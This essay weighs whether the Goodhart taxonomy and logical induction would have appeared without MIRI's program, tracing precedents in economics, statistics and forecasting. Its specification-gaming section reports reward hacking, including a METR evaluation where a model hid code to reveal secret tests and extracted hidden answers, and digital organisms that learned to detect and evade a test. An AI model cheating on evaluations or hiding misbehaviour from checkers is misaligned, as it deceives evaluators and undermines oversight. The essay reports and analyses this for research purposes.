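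The top-scoring option can be the right choice even if it disappoints. With both variances equal to 1, the top scorer among a hundred options has an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. The best option is worth about 2.5, but someone who sees only the scores can't identify it, and every lower-scoring option has a lower expected value. Garrabrant therefore recommends taking the top scorer. He calls regressional failure the most benign kind and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest kind to beat, since a Bayesian reasoner can discount the scores. Both claims can be true, because discounting corrects the overestimate but doesn't recover the lost value.

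Garrabrant's advice to take the top-scoring option is sound for normally distributed errors, which the 2018 paper assumes, but his post allows any kind of noise. Suppose a thousand options are worth between 1 and 10, and each one's score usually equals its value. One time in a hundred, a fault adds a random amount in the millions to the score, whatever the option is worth. The top-scoring option will almost certainly be one with a faulty score, worth 5.5 on average, while an option that scores exactly 10 is sure to be worth 10. Taking the top score is therefore a mistake, even though the error is independent of the value and so fits the post's definition of regressional failure.

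The distribution of the errors therefore matters as much as their cause. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved in general that the form depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The taxonomy's four kinds don't include this distinction, which a designer would want to know when deciding how hard to optimize.

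For an extremal failure, Garrabrant gives the reverse advice, which is to stop short of the proxy's maximum, for example by quantilizing. In his mathematical example, the proxy and the true value are correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Choosing a point with a moderately high proxy also raises the true value, but the point with the highest proxy is at the edge of the circle, where the true value is back to zero. Two proxies may therefore require opposite policies even if they look equally good over the range people have observed.

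### What was already known

Most of this has precedents in economics, management and statistics. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975, and Garrabrant thinks Goodhart's law mainly concerned adversarial failure. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about regressional failure, and that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories don't match the older formulations, which nobody had stated formally.

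In the 1970s, the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a law similar to Goodhart's. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant say Campbell arguably came before Goodhart. Campbell's law is about adversarial failure, and they named a subtype of that failure after him.

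Steven Kerr's 1975 paper on "rewarding A, while hoping for B", which the off-switch paper cites, is about incentives inside organizations. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but mostly reward research. Kerr's cases are adversarial in the taxonomy's sense, although nobody in them needs to be hostile or dishonest, since professors who neglect their teaching are only responding to what their universities reward. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a bounty that had the same effect in French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

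The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to past data can't be trusted to predict the effects of a new policy, because people will change their behavior in response. This critique falls between Garrabrant's causal and adversarial categories. The government's action breaks the relationship found in the past data, as in a causal failure, but it does so through people with their own aims, as in an adversarial one.

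James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose three options are all worth nothing, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will then appear to be worth 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian discount, so they had described regressional failure, calculated its size and proposed a remedy eleven years before the taxonomy. Garrabrant didn't claim otherwise. His post lists the optimizer's curse as an example of the regressional kind, along with regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century.

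None of these authors made extremal failure its own category, but statisticians had long warned against extrapolating beyond the data, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out the connection. The taxonomy's contribution was to treat extrapolation and the optimizer's curse as parts of the same subject as corrupt officials and falsified grades, and to examine how the remedies differ. It also clearly distinguished choosing a high score from causing one. This is a useful synthesis, but nearly all of its parts were available by 2006.

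### From a boat race to a master list

AI researchers had started to look for causes before Garrabrant's post. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The paper cited examples from many fields as evidence of a deep and general problem, and listed several ways it can arise. A learned reward function may give absurdly high rewards to some unusual inputs. A correlation that the designer relied on may break down under strong optimization, which the paper called Goodhart's law and credited to economics. In a special case of Goodhart's law, the objective has a component that amplifies itself. The paper came out eighteen months before Garrabrant's taxonomy, so its idea of sorting the causes can't have come from there.

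*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016, describes the best-known case of specification gaming. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Clark and Amodei found the case by accident. They had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score reflected the goal of finishing the race. They refer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and don't mention MIRI.

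Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organized a much larger collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which appeared in March 2018. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures, and chose 27 from more than 90 submissions. The anecdotes represent the work of over 50 people. Fewer than 27 are failures, because some describe impressive solutions or parallels with biology. The organizers trace the idea to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University over a decade earlier, well before agent foundations existed. The paper connects the stories to Campbell's and Goodhart's laws and to AI safety, and a later version cites a MIRI report in that discussion, but the cases came from the researchers who had seen them.

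Many of the cases were old. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and measured success by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. It achieved near-perfect scores by applying so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero force.

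Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, compiled a master list the following month. In her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she included only clear hacks, not merely suboptimal behavior. She took cases from existing lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to submit more through a form. The list grew from about 30 cases to around 60 by April 2020, according to DeepMind (2020). Krakovna's post doesn't mention the taxonomy, which had come out a few months before.

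### Why someone would have noticed

Anyone who trains a system hard on a flawed proxy is likely to see failures of this kind, and the results are often funny enough to retell. The evolutionary researchers seldom published their stories, because an exploited bug usually interfered with the experiment they wanted to report. Compiling the stories only required someone willing to write them down, and by 2018 several people were doing so independently.

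Specification gaming has since become hard to ignore. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

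| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | (none given) |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. An evaluator who had never heard of Goodhart's law would still have to decide how to score such attempts, and that decision changes the result by a factor of more than twenty.

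Even MIRI now relies partly on others' records of reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, Rogero (2026) credits DeepMind researchers with chronicling the early cases, including a boat that goes in circles. He describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating, then coordinated cyberattacks. He finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed.

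### What a list leaves out

A defender of the taxonomy can answer that a list shows how often proxies fail but not what to do about it. The evolutionary researchers usually patched whatever had gone wrong, and often they soon needed another patch. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump, and at first rewarded them for how high their center of gravity got. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded them for raising the block that started closest to the ground. Some grew into long poles with heavy heads, which fell over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the algorithm broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

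In the taxonomy's terms, the carbon project was an extremal failure. The physicists had a well-tested energy model, but it had never been applied to arrangements like these. They could have addressed the cause by keeping the search near arrangements that physicists already understood, instead of correcting one impossible arrangement at a time, though this might have made it harder to find the new structure they wanted.

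The strongest case for sorting failures by cause involves adversaries. Charles Ofria tried to remove mutations that made his digital organisms replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated the fast ones. This favored organisms that could hide their speed, and they evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When he changed the test to resemble their normal environment, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them still passed.

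METR has a similar worry about language models. It considers GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehavior a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Punishing every detected exploit is reasonable if the flaw lies only in the proxy, but it can backfire if the model can work around the people checking it.

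It is unclear whether Ofria's case counts as adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define such failure by the presence of an agent with different goals, but Ofria's organisms had no intentions, and evolution merely preserved those that passed his test. Ofria also didn't need the taxonomy to find a solution. He eventually tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. On how to address adversarial failure in general, Garrabrant admits that "we understand very little about how to do this", and warns that his main suggestion isn't a good plan.

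Researchers outside the program also proposed general remedies. For the boat race, OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate people, asking people to rate its behavior, or training it on many similar games so that it would infer a sensible goal. Clark and Amodei described extremal failure a year before Garrabrant named it, warning that training on many games could extrapolate badly to new situations and that a learned reward function might have "unnatural" regions of high reward.

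### Whether the classification changed anyone's research

Most later authors mention the four kinds and then take their own approach. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them as related work, then uses real-world case studies to develop its own framework for reducing the harm metrics do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Manheim and Garrabrant for elaborating on Goodhart's law, then gives its own explanation of why the effect occurs in reinforcement learning and uses this explanation to devise new methods. Both papers would probably have been much the same without the taxonomy.

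Krakovna and Kumar (2019) used the Goodhart taxonomy more directly in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They tried to match its four kinds to another classification of safety problems, which separates specification from robustness and assurance. So Krakovna, who kept the best-known list of specification gaming examples, found the taxonomy worth using. But they were trying to make two classifications consistent, which is a more limited use than choosing a different experiment or fix because of the taxonomy.

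The taxonomy probably came closest to influencing experiments in a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They optimized language models against an imperfect reward model and measured how the true score rose and then fell. They used Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect to discuss the results, which helped them separate ordinary noise from failures at the extremes. But engineers already had a practical reason to measure the curve, and could have done so without names for its causes.

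The taxonomy has therefore been more useful for explaining results than for producing them. Such explanations have some value, especially in a field where people use "Goodhart's law" for almost any disappointment with a metric. The lack of new results is unsurprising, since most of the remedies were already known and none was known for the adversarial case.

### The likely delay

The phenomenon would have become known just as soon without the program. The failures were in the literature by the 1990s, the boat race was public a year before the taxonomy, and the evolutionary researchers had their own reasons for publishing their collection. Someone else could have compiled Krakovna's list, which by her own estimate took her only about ten hours to create and maintain in its first year or so. Without the program, a convenient master list would have been delayed by at most about a year.

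It is harder to estimate when a similar classification would have appeared without Garrabrant. Manheim had published an essay on Goodhart's law and the difficulty of measurement in 2016, so he might have produced one anyway, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already had a partial list of causes. By 2022, many more researchers were optimizing against learned reward models and needed to explain why the results got worse. But academics who had the component ideas in 2006 left them in separate fields for eleven years, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang divided the subject differently. A comparable classification would probably have appeared one to five years later. It might well have had three categories or six, and there is little reason to think the difference would have hurt research much.

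## Logical induction and earlier work on logical probability

Like the Goodhart taxonomy, logical induction combined ideas that already existed in separate fields. Philosophers and logicians had been writing about uncertainty over mathematical facts since at least 1950, and by 2005 statisticians had a method very close to the one Garrabrant and colleagues used in 2016. But nobody had applied this method to uncertainty about mathematics, and hardly anyone was trying to.

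### Why probability theory requires knowing everything

A person may be unsure what a computer will print because he does not know its input, or because he knows the program and the input but has not had time to work out the result. Ordinary probability theory deals well with the first kind of uncertainty but cannot represent the second, which is called logical uncertainty.

The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies every true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit first.

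Mathematicians have sensible beliefs about things they haven't worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a large number *N* that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that *N* is prime is about 1/ln *N*, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, even though whether *N* is prime is not a matter of chance.

In the usual argument for the rules of probability, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose him money. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookie can make a Dutch book just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. So nobody can be safe from every Dutch book without knowing all of mathematics.

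### Gaifman's theorem

Gaifman's coherent probabilities, which give every theorem probability 1, must also add up. If the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, then

$$P(\varphi \lor \psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi).$$

He proved that the probabilities meet these conditions exactly when they come from a probability measure μ on the models of the theory, which are the mathematical structures that satisfy its axioms:

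$$P(\varphi) = \mu(\{M : \varphi \text{ is true in } M\}).$$

The axioms of arithmetic have many models because they leave some statements undecided. If a reasoner puts 60% of his probability on models in which an undecided statement is true, that statement has probability 0.6. But a theorem is true in every model, so it always has probability 1. Coherent probabilities can therefore express doubt about which model the axioms describe, but not about the digits of π, because the value of each digit is a theorem.

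No program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. It would have to assign probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one, and logicians have shown that no program can always tell the two apart. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) compares a coherent distribution to what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever. Gaifman described the beliefs a good reasoner should end up with, but gave no procedure for deciding what to believe along the way.

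### Partial answers from 1950 to 2014

The logician Jerzy Łoś put probabilities directly on sentences in 1955, before Gaifman did. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out in 1950 that coherence is too strict a requirement for a limited reasoner, and he proposed a weaker condition. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities that change through thinking alone, as a chess player's do when he analyzes a position before another move is played.

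In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person should have to respect an implication only after proving it. This removes the absurdity about π, but it allows almost any probabilities before the proof. In a 2014 report for MIRI, Paul Christiano also relaxed the rule until someone proves the implication. Hacking wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument to match, so that a reasoner would have to avoid only some losing bets. Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but say their own approach is quite similar in spirit.

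Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a paper on reasoners with limited powers of deduction. It sketched a way for them to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic. The 2016 paper cites his work from 1964 and 1982 but not his 2004 paper, which is closer to its topic.

A group of computer scientists in Australia took up the 1964 and 1982 papers at about the same time as the program. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) wanted probabilities that an automated reasoner could learn from. For instance, as the reasoner sees more cases of a general law, its belief in the law should approach certainty. They proved that probabilities with all the properties they wanted exist, but discussed only briefly, at the end, how a real system might approximate them. They had presented the work at a workshop in New York in 2011, so their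 interest in the subject didn't depend on the program.

No program can compute their probabilities. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that a computable procedure that learns to believe every true statement of the form "every *x* has this property" will disbelieve some true statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*".

Demski had published a more modest proposal in 2012. It defines a statement's probability as the chance that the statement ends up in a theory built by drawing statements at random, with simpler ones more likely, and adding each one unless it contradicts those already added. A program can approximate these probabilities by searching for longer and longer proofs of contradiction, and its estimates become coherent in the limit.

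Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee, because a program can meet it even if it gives a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. If the theorem is about the result of a long computation, the program's probabilities might not be useful until it had run the computation, and by then nobody would need them. In 2014 there was still no standard for judging beliefs before a proof is found.

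### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as the price of a share in a statement. The share pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 70% must be willing to buy or sell shares in it for 70 cents.

Suppose A implies B, but the reasoner prices A at 0.70 and B at 0.50. A trader can sell a share of A and buy a share of B, which leaves 0.20 in cash.

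| Which statements are true | Trader pays on A | Trader receives on B | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Only B | 0 | 1.00 | +1.20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

The trader can't lose, and he needs no opinion about whether A or B is true. He can repeat the trade every day and earn as much as he likes if the reasoner keeps the same prices.

In the fourth case, A is true and B is false, and the trader loses 0.80. Only the proof that A implies B rules this case out. The framework therefore includes a "deductive process", a program that releases more proven statements each day. A trader's holdings are valued each day under every assignment of true and false to statements that fits what the process has released so far. The assignments only have to follow the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not", since checking for deeper contradictions might never finish.

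A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all remaining assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader is polynomial-time if the time needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Traders can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process has shown that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even though the axioms may never settle which.

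The criterion gives Hacking's suggestion a precise form. A reasoner only has to avoid the Dutch books that an efficient bookie could keep finding and profit from forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the philosophers' Dutch book arguments were a key inspiration, along with Scott Aaronson's essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

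It isn't obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because the traders see the day's prices before they trade. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price.

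The solution is to allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. For a single statement, let *T*(*p*) be the number of shares he buys at price *p*, with sales counted as negative. The algorithm looks for a price that the following adjustment leaves unchanged:

$$p \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\bigr).$$

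At such a price, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at 1, or sells at 0. He can't profit, because no share is ever worth more than 1 or less than 0. With many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them that the trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, which adds up to less than 1 dollar over all time.

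This handles one trader, but the criterion is about all of them. The algorithm therefore lists every polynomial-time trader and combines them into one. It gives each trader a version with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars and so on, and shrinks any trade that might lose more than the budget. It then multiplies the trades of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> and adds everything up. The most that the whole combination can lose is

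$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

No trader on the list can exploit the market, because the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader never gains even 1 dollar. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, since it would get a fixed fraction of those profits and lose at most 2 dollars on all the other traders.

### Properties and limits

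Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of their requirements, that a program can compute it and that nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow from the criterion. The main results are these:

- The probability of each statement settles down, and the final probabilities are coherent in Gaifman's sense.
- If a quick program can write down an endless series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities, even if their proofs are far too long for it to have seen.
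- If a series of statements looks random to every efficient trader, the reasoner learns how often they are true. It gives about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, as long as there is no efficient way to predict the digits.
- The reasoner never becomes certain of a statement that the axioms leave undecided.
- The reasoner comes to know its own current probabilities, and to trust its later opinions more than its present ones.

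The second result shows how the criterion works. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input, "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program would prove it. If the reasoner keeps pricing such statements at 0.90, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a 10-cent profit and buy another. He never risks more than 90 cents, but his profits have no limit. The reasoner must therefore learn the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

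The result about self-knowledge is the furthest from anything in the older literature. If a statement is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 80% today, then the reasoner's probability approaches 80% and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below 80%.

All of this holds only in the long run, so a reasoner could believe nonsense for the first billion days and still meet the criterion. There is no general way to calculate how long to wait. A program that could determine when the price of any theorem would come within a given distance of 1 could also decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it simulates a growing list of traders and finds its prices by trying one set after another.

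Nobody can direct the algorithm to a particular question, either. The philosopher David Corfield read the paper and objected, in the discussion under Yuan's post, that this left out what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a particular conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting topics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's five authors, replied that if mathematicians have some efficient procedure for making good guesses, one of the traders uses it, and the market must become at least as accurate. This is correct, but it is little help to someone who wants to know this year how likely one conjecture is to be true.

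The algorithm also fails Hutter and colleagues' requirement about general laws. Sawin and Demski's proof shows that this was unavoidable, given the requirements it does meet.

### How Garrabrant found it

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* is unusually good evidence of how hard logical induction was to discover, because it includes the failures. By December 2013 he had a proposal for assigning probabilities to the different ways of completing a theory. He described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski said it was either wrong or equivalent to his own proposal. Garrabrant writes that Demski was right and had the better proposal, and that Demski turned out to be "almost the only person" trying to do the same thing.

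So two people had reached similar proposals independently. This is a case of multiple discovery, but of an early step that they later gave up on. It suggests that anyone who worked on the problem could get that far, and that very few people were working on it.

In August 2014 the two of them visited MIRI and discussed the probability that a late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed the Benford test. By Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many large collections begin with a 1. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody can compute the first digits of its larger values. An algorithm passes the test if it learns to assign a probability of about 30% to the claim that such a value begins with a 1, and does equally well on other series of statements that look random.

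Garrabrant and his group in Los Angeles spent about six months trying to find an algorithm that passed their own test. In March 2015 he found one, but he considered it "really hacky and ugly". He also noticed that its probability for a single statement might never converge. Demski's method produced probabilities that converged but didn't pass the test. Garrabrant decided to look for one algorithm that could do both.

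By November 2015 he had a cleaner way to pass the test, based on "sleeping experts", advisers who may decline to give a prediction on some days and are judged only on the days when they make one. In February 2016 he realized that both of his goals were special cases of one condition. The condition is that a gambler who starts with limited money, sees the probabilities each day and chooses when to bet should not be able to win an unlimited amount.

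He told his colleagues at MIRI, and Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could restrict the gamblers to continuous strategies. The two of them proved the central result that same day. The group then spent six months cleaning up the theory, though the algorithm needed little improvement. For much of that time, they weren't sure whether to make the theory public.

The proof was therefore quick once someone had asked the right question, but finding that question took more than two years. A stronger mathematician might have needed less time, but would first have needed a reason to start. MacIver's explanation for novelty, that hardly anyone works on the subject, fits this case very well.

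At least one other researcher was interested. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the mathematician Terence Tao mentioned a 2015 proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory. Tao added that the proposal didn't yet have much of a rigorous framework. Barak had noticed the same gap a year before the program filled it, and he had the technical skill to work on it.

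### The same method in statistics

The earlier work most similar to logical induction is about weather forecasts and coin tosses, so a search for work on logical uncertainty would miss it. In 2001 Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk published *Probability and Finance*, which rebuilds probability theory as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities, and a skeptic bets against them without risking more than he has. The forecasts are good if the skeptic doesn't get rich. Garrabrant thought of nearly the same condition fifteen years later.

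In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer turned the game into a way of making forecasts, which they called defensive forecasting. Suppose the skeptic has to say in advance how many shares *S*(*p*) he will buy at each price *p*, and that *S* is continuous. If the outcome *y* is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, he gains

$$S(p)\,(y - p).$$

If *S*(*p*) is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the skeptic gains nothing. If the skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and if he would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0, so he can't gain in either case. This is the pricing step of logical induction for a single statement. Leonid Levin used a related fixed-point argument in his work on randomness in the 1970s.

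| | Defensive forecasting (2005) | Logical induction (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a probability | One event at a time | Every statement in a language, again each day |
| When the answer arrives | Before the next forecast | After any delay, or never |
| Who bets | A continuous gambler, who may combine several strategies | All continuous polynomial-time traders, combined |
| Why safe prices exist | A continuous function can't change sign without reaching zero | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |
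| How to value the bets | By the money won so far | By their worth in every case not yet ruled out |

Most of what was new is in the second and last rows. A weather forecaster finds out every evening whether it rained, so the skeptic's wealth is always known. In mathematics, a proof may take a thousand years to find, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues had to define what it means to win money on bets that may never pay out, and then keep every trader within a budget under that definition. This was more than a routine extension, though someone who knew defensive forecasting would already have had a large part of the construction.

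Research on calibration had already run into the difficulty posed by the paradoxical statement about its own price. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when he says 30%, and likewise for every other number. In 1985 Philip Dawid described a sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so no fixed method of forecasting can be calibrated on it. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can succeed on any sequence. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster showed that he can succeed without randomizing if the tests of his calibration are continuous. Taylor proposed the same remedy in 2016.

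### Did the program borrow the method?

Garrabrant and colleagues' paper cites many works, going back to Boole, but none by Shafer, Vovk, Foster or Vohra. The closest earlier work they name is a 2012 paper on prediction markets by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, which used betting to design a learning algorithm. They describe their own results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

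A missing citation is weak evidence of independence, and here it is misleading in one respect, because the program did learn something from academic research on learning algorithms. Sleeping experts came from that research. Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire and colleagues published a well-known paper on them in 1997, calling them "specialists". The 2016 paper doesn't cite Freund either, although *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes sleeping experts as "pretty close" to what happens in logical induction.

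The continuity condition probably didn't come from Vovk's work. According to Garrabrant, Taylor suggested it because of its similarity to reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI idea that lets programs reason about other programs like themselves without running into paradoxes. This account is specific and plausible. The program most likely reinvented the central step of defensive forecasting without knowing about it. If so, Vovk and his colleagues have priority for the method by eleven years, and the program was the first to apply it to logic.

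### What academics did afterwards

Theoretical computer scientists later came close to logical induction on their own. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration to address fairness. Medical predictions can be calibrated for patients as a whole but badly wrong for some smaller group, so multicalibration requires calibration within every group that an efficient test can pick out. A logical inductor has a similar property, because otherwise a trader who could pick out a series of statements with biased prices would profit from them.

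Cynthia Dwork and colleagues went further in 2021 with outcome indistinguishability. By this standard, predictions are good if no efficient algorithm can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. This is very close in spirit to how a logical inductor treats the digits of π. The digits aren't random, but anyone who can't tell them from random ones should assign a 10% probability to each possible value of a given digit.

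Neither line of work started from logical uncertainty, and both deal with people or events whose outcomes someone can observe. They suggest that the general standard of passing every efficient test would have become familiar by about 2020 without agent foundations, but not that anyone would have applied it to theorems.

The two traditions have stayed largely apart. Juan Carlos Perdomo and Benjamin Recht's 2025 tutorial, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, credits Vovk with pioneering the approach and uses it to derive simple algorithms for calibration and for combining expert advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies the ideas of logical induction to decisions. Their agent repeatedly tests every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follows those whose promised rewards it actually receives. Conitzer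 is an established academic, but because Demski is a co-author, the paper isn't evidence of what academics would have done alone.

### How much later it would have come

The case for a short delay is that every ingredient was available. Philosophers had stated the problem many times, Hacking had asked for a weaker Dutch book argument, and Aaronson had argued that the answer should involve limits on computation. Vovk and his colleagues had the pricing step. Once Garrabrant had the right condition, he and Taylor needed only a day for the main proof. Barak or someone else who knew both complexity theory and calibration research could have done the same, particularly after multicalibration made such conditions popular.

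In the discussion under Yuan's post, the mathematician John Baez predicted that a theory of probability for mathematical statements would be important for developing AI that can do mathematics. Far more people work on such AI now than in 2016, so the reason to try to develop the theory has also grown.

The case for a long delay is that people had already had plenty of time. It took 49 years for anyone to produce a satisfactory version of Hacking's suggestion. Defensive forecasting and Gaifman's paper on limited resources appeared within about a year of each other, and nobody connected them in the following eleven years. The people who understood defensive forecasting could check their forecasts against real outcomes and didn't need logic. Hutter and colleagues cared about the logic but were looking for ideal probabilities, not a way to judge imperfect ones. Engineers who build theorem-proving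 systems can also train a model to guess which statements are true without any theory of what makes those guesses rational.

The argument from the long delay seems stronger to me than the one from the shortness of the final proof, because someone could have found the same proof as early as 2005.

 The years since 2016 can't settle the matter, since anyone likely to find the idea could simply read about it.

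Without the program, coherence in the limit would have come no later, because Demski published a method for it in 2012, before he worked with MIRI. The pricing step also already existed. A criterion based on efficient bookies might have taken another five to ten years, since it needed only someone who took both Hacking and complexity theory seriously. The full result, with an algorithm for every statement of a language and proofs about self-knowledge and self-trust, needed someone who also cared about agents that reason about themselves, and few people outside the program did. It would probably have come five to twenty years later, and ten is a reasonable single guess.

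## Whether the academic work was itself prompted by the program

Few academics took up logical uncertainty after 2016, but several published on shutdown and reward hacking within a few years of MIRI's first papers. A skeptic can cite their work as a sign that the program's ideas would have emerged without MIRI, but only if MIRI didn't prompt that work.

### Direct influence and common causes

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that academics were equally likely to have been close to an idea or far from it. Two years after the program publishes the idea, an academic paper on it appears. If the academics had never heard of the program, they might have had a 40% chance of writing the paper by then if they were close, and a 5% chance if they were far away. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they were close rises from 50% to

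$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 89\%.$$

Now suppose they had read the program's paper. They no longer had to think of the idea themselves, so their chance of writing about it may be much the same whether or not they had been close to finding it. If that chance is 60% in both cases, the probability that they were close stays at 50%, and their paper, however good, is no evidence about what they would have done alone.

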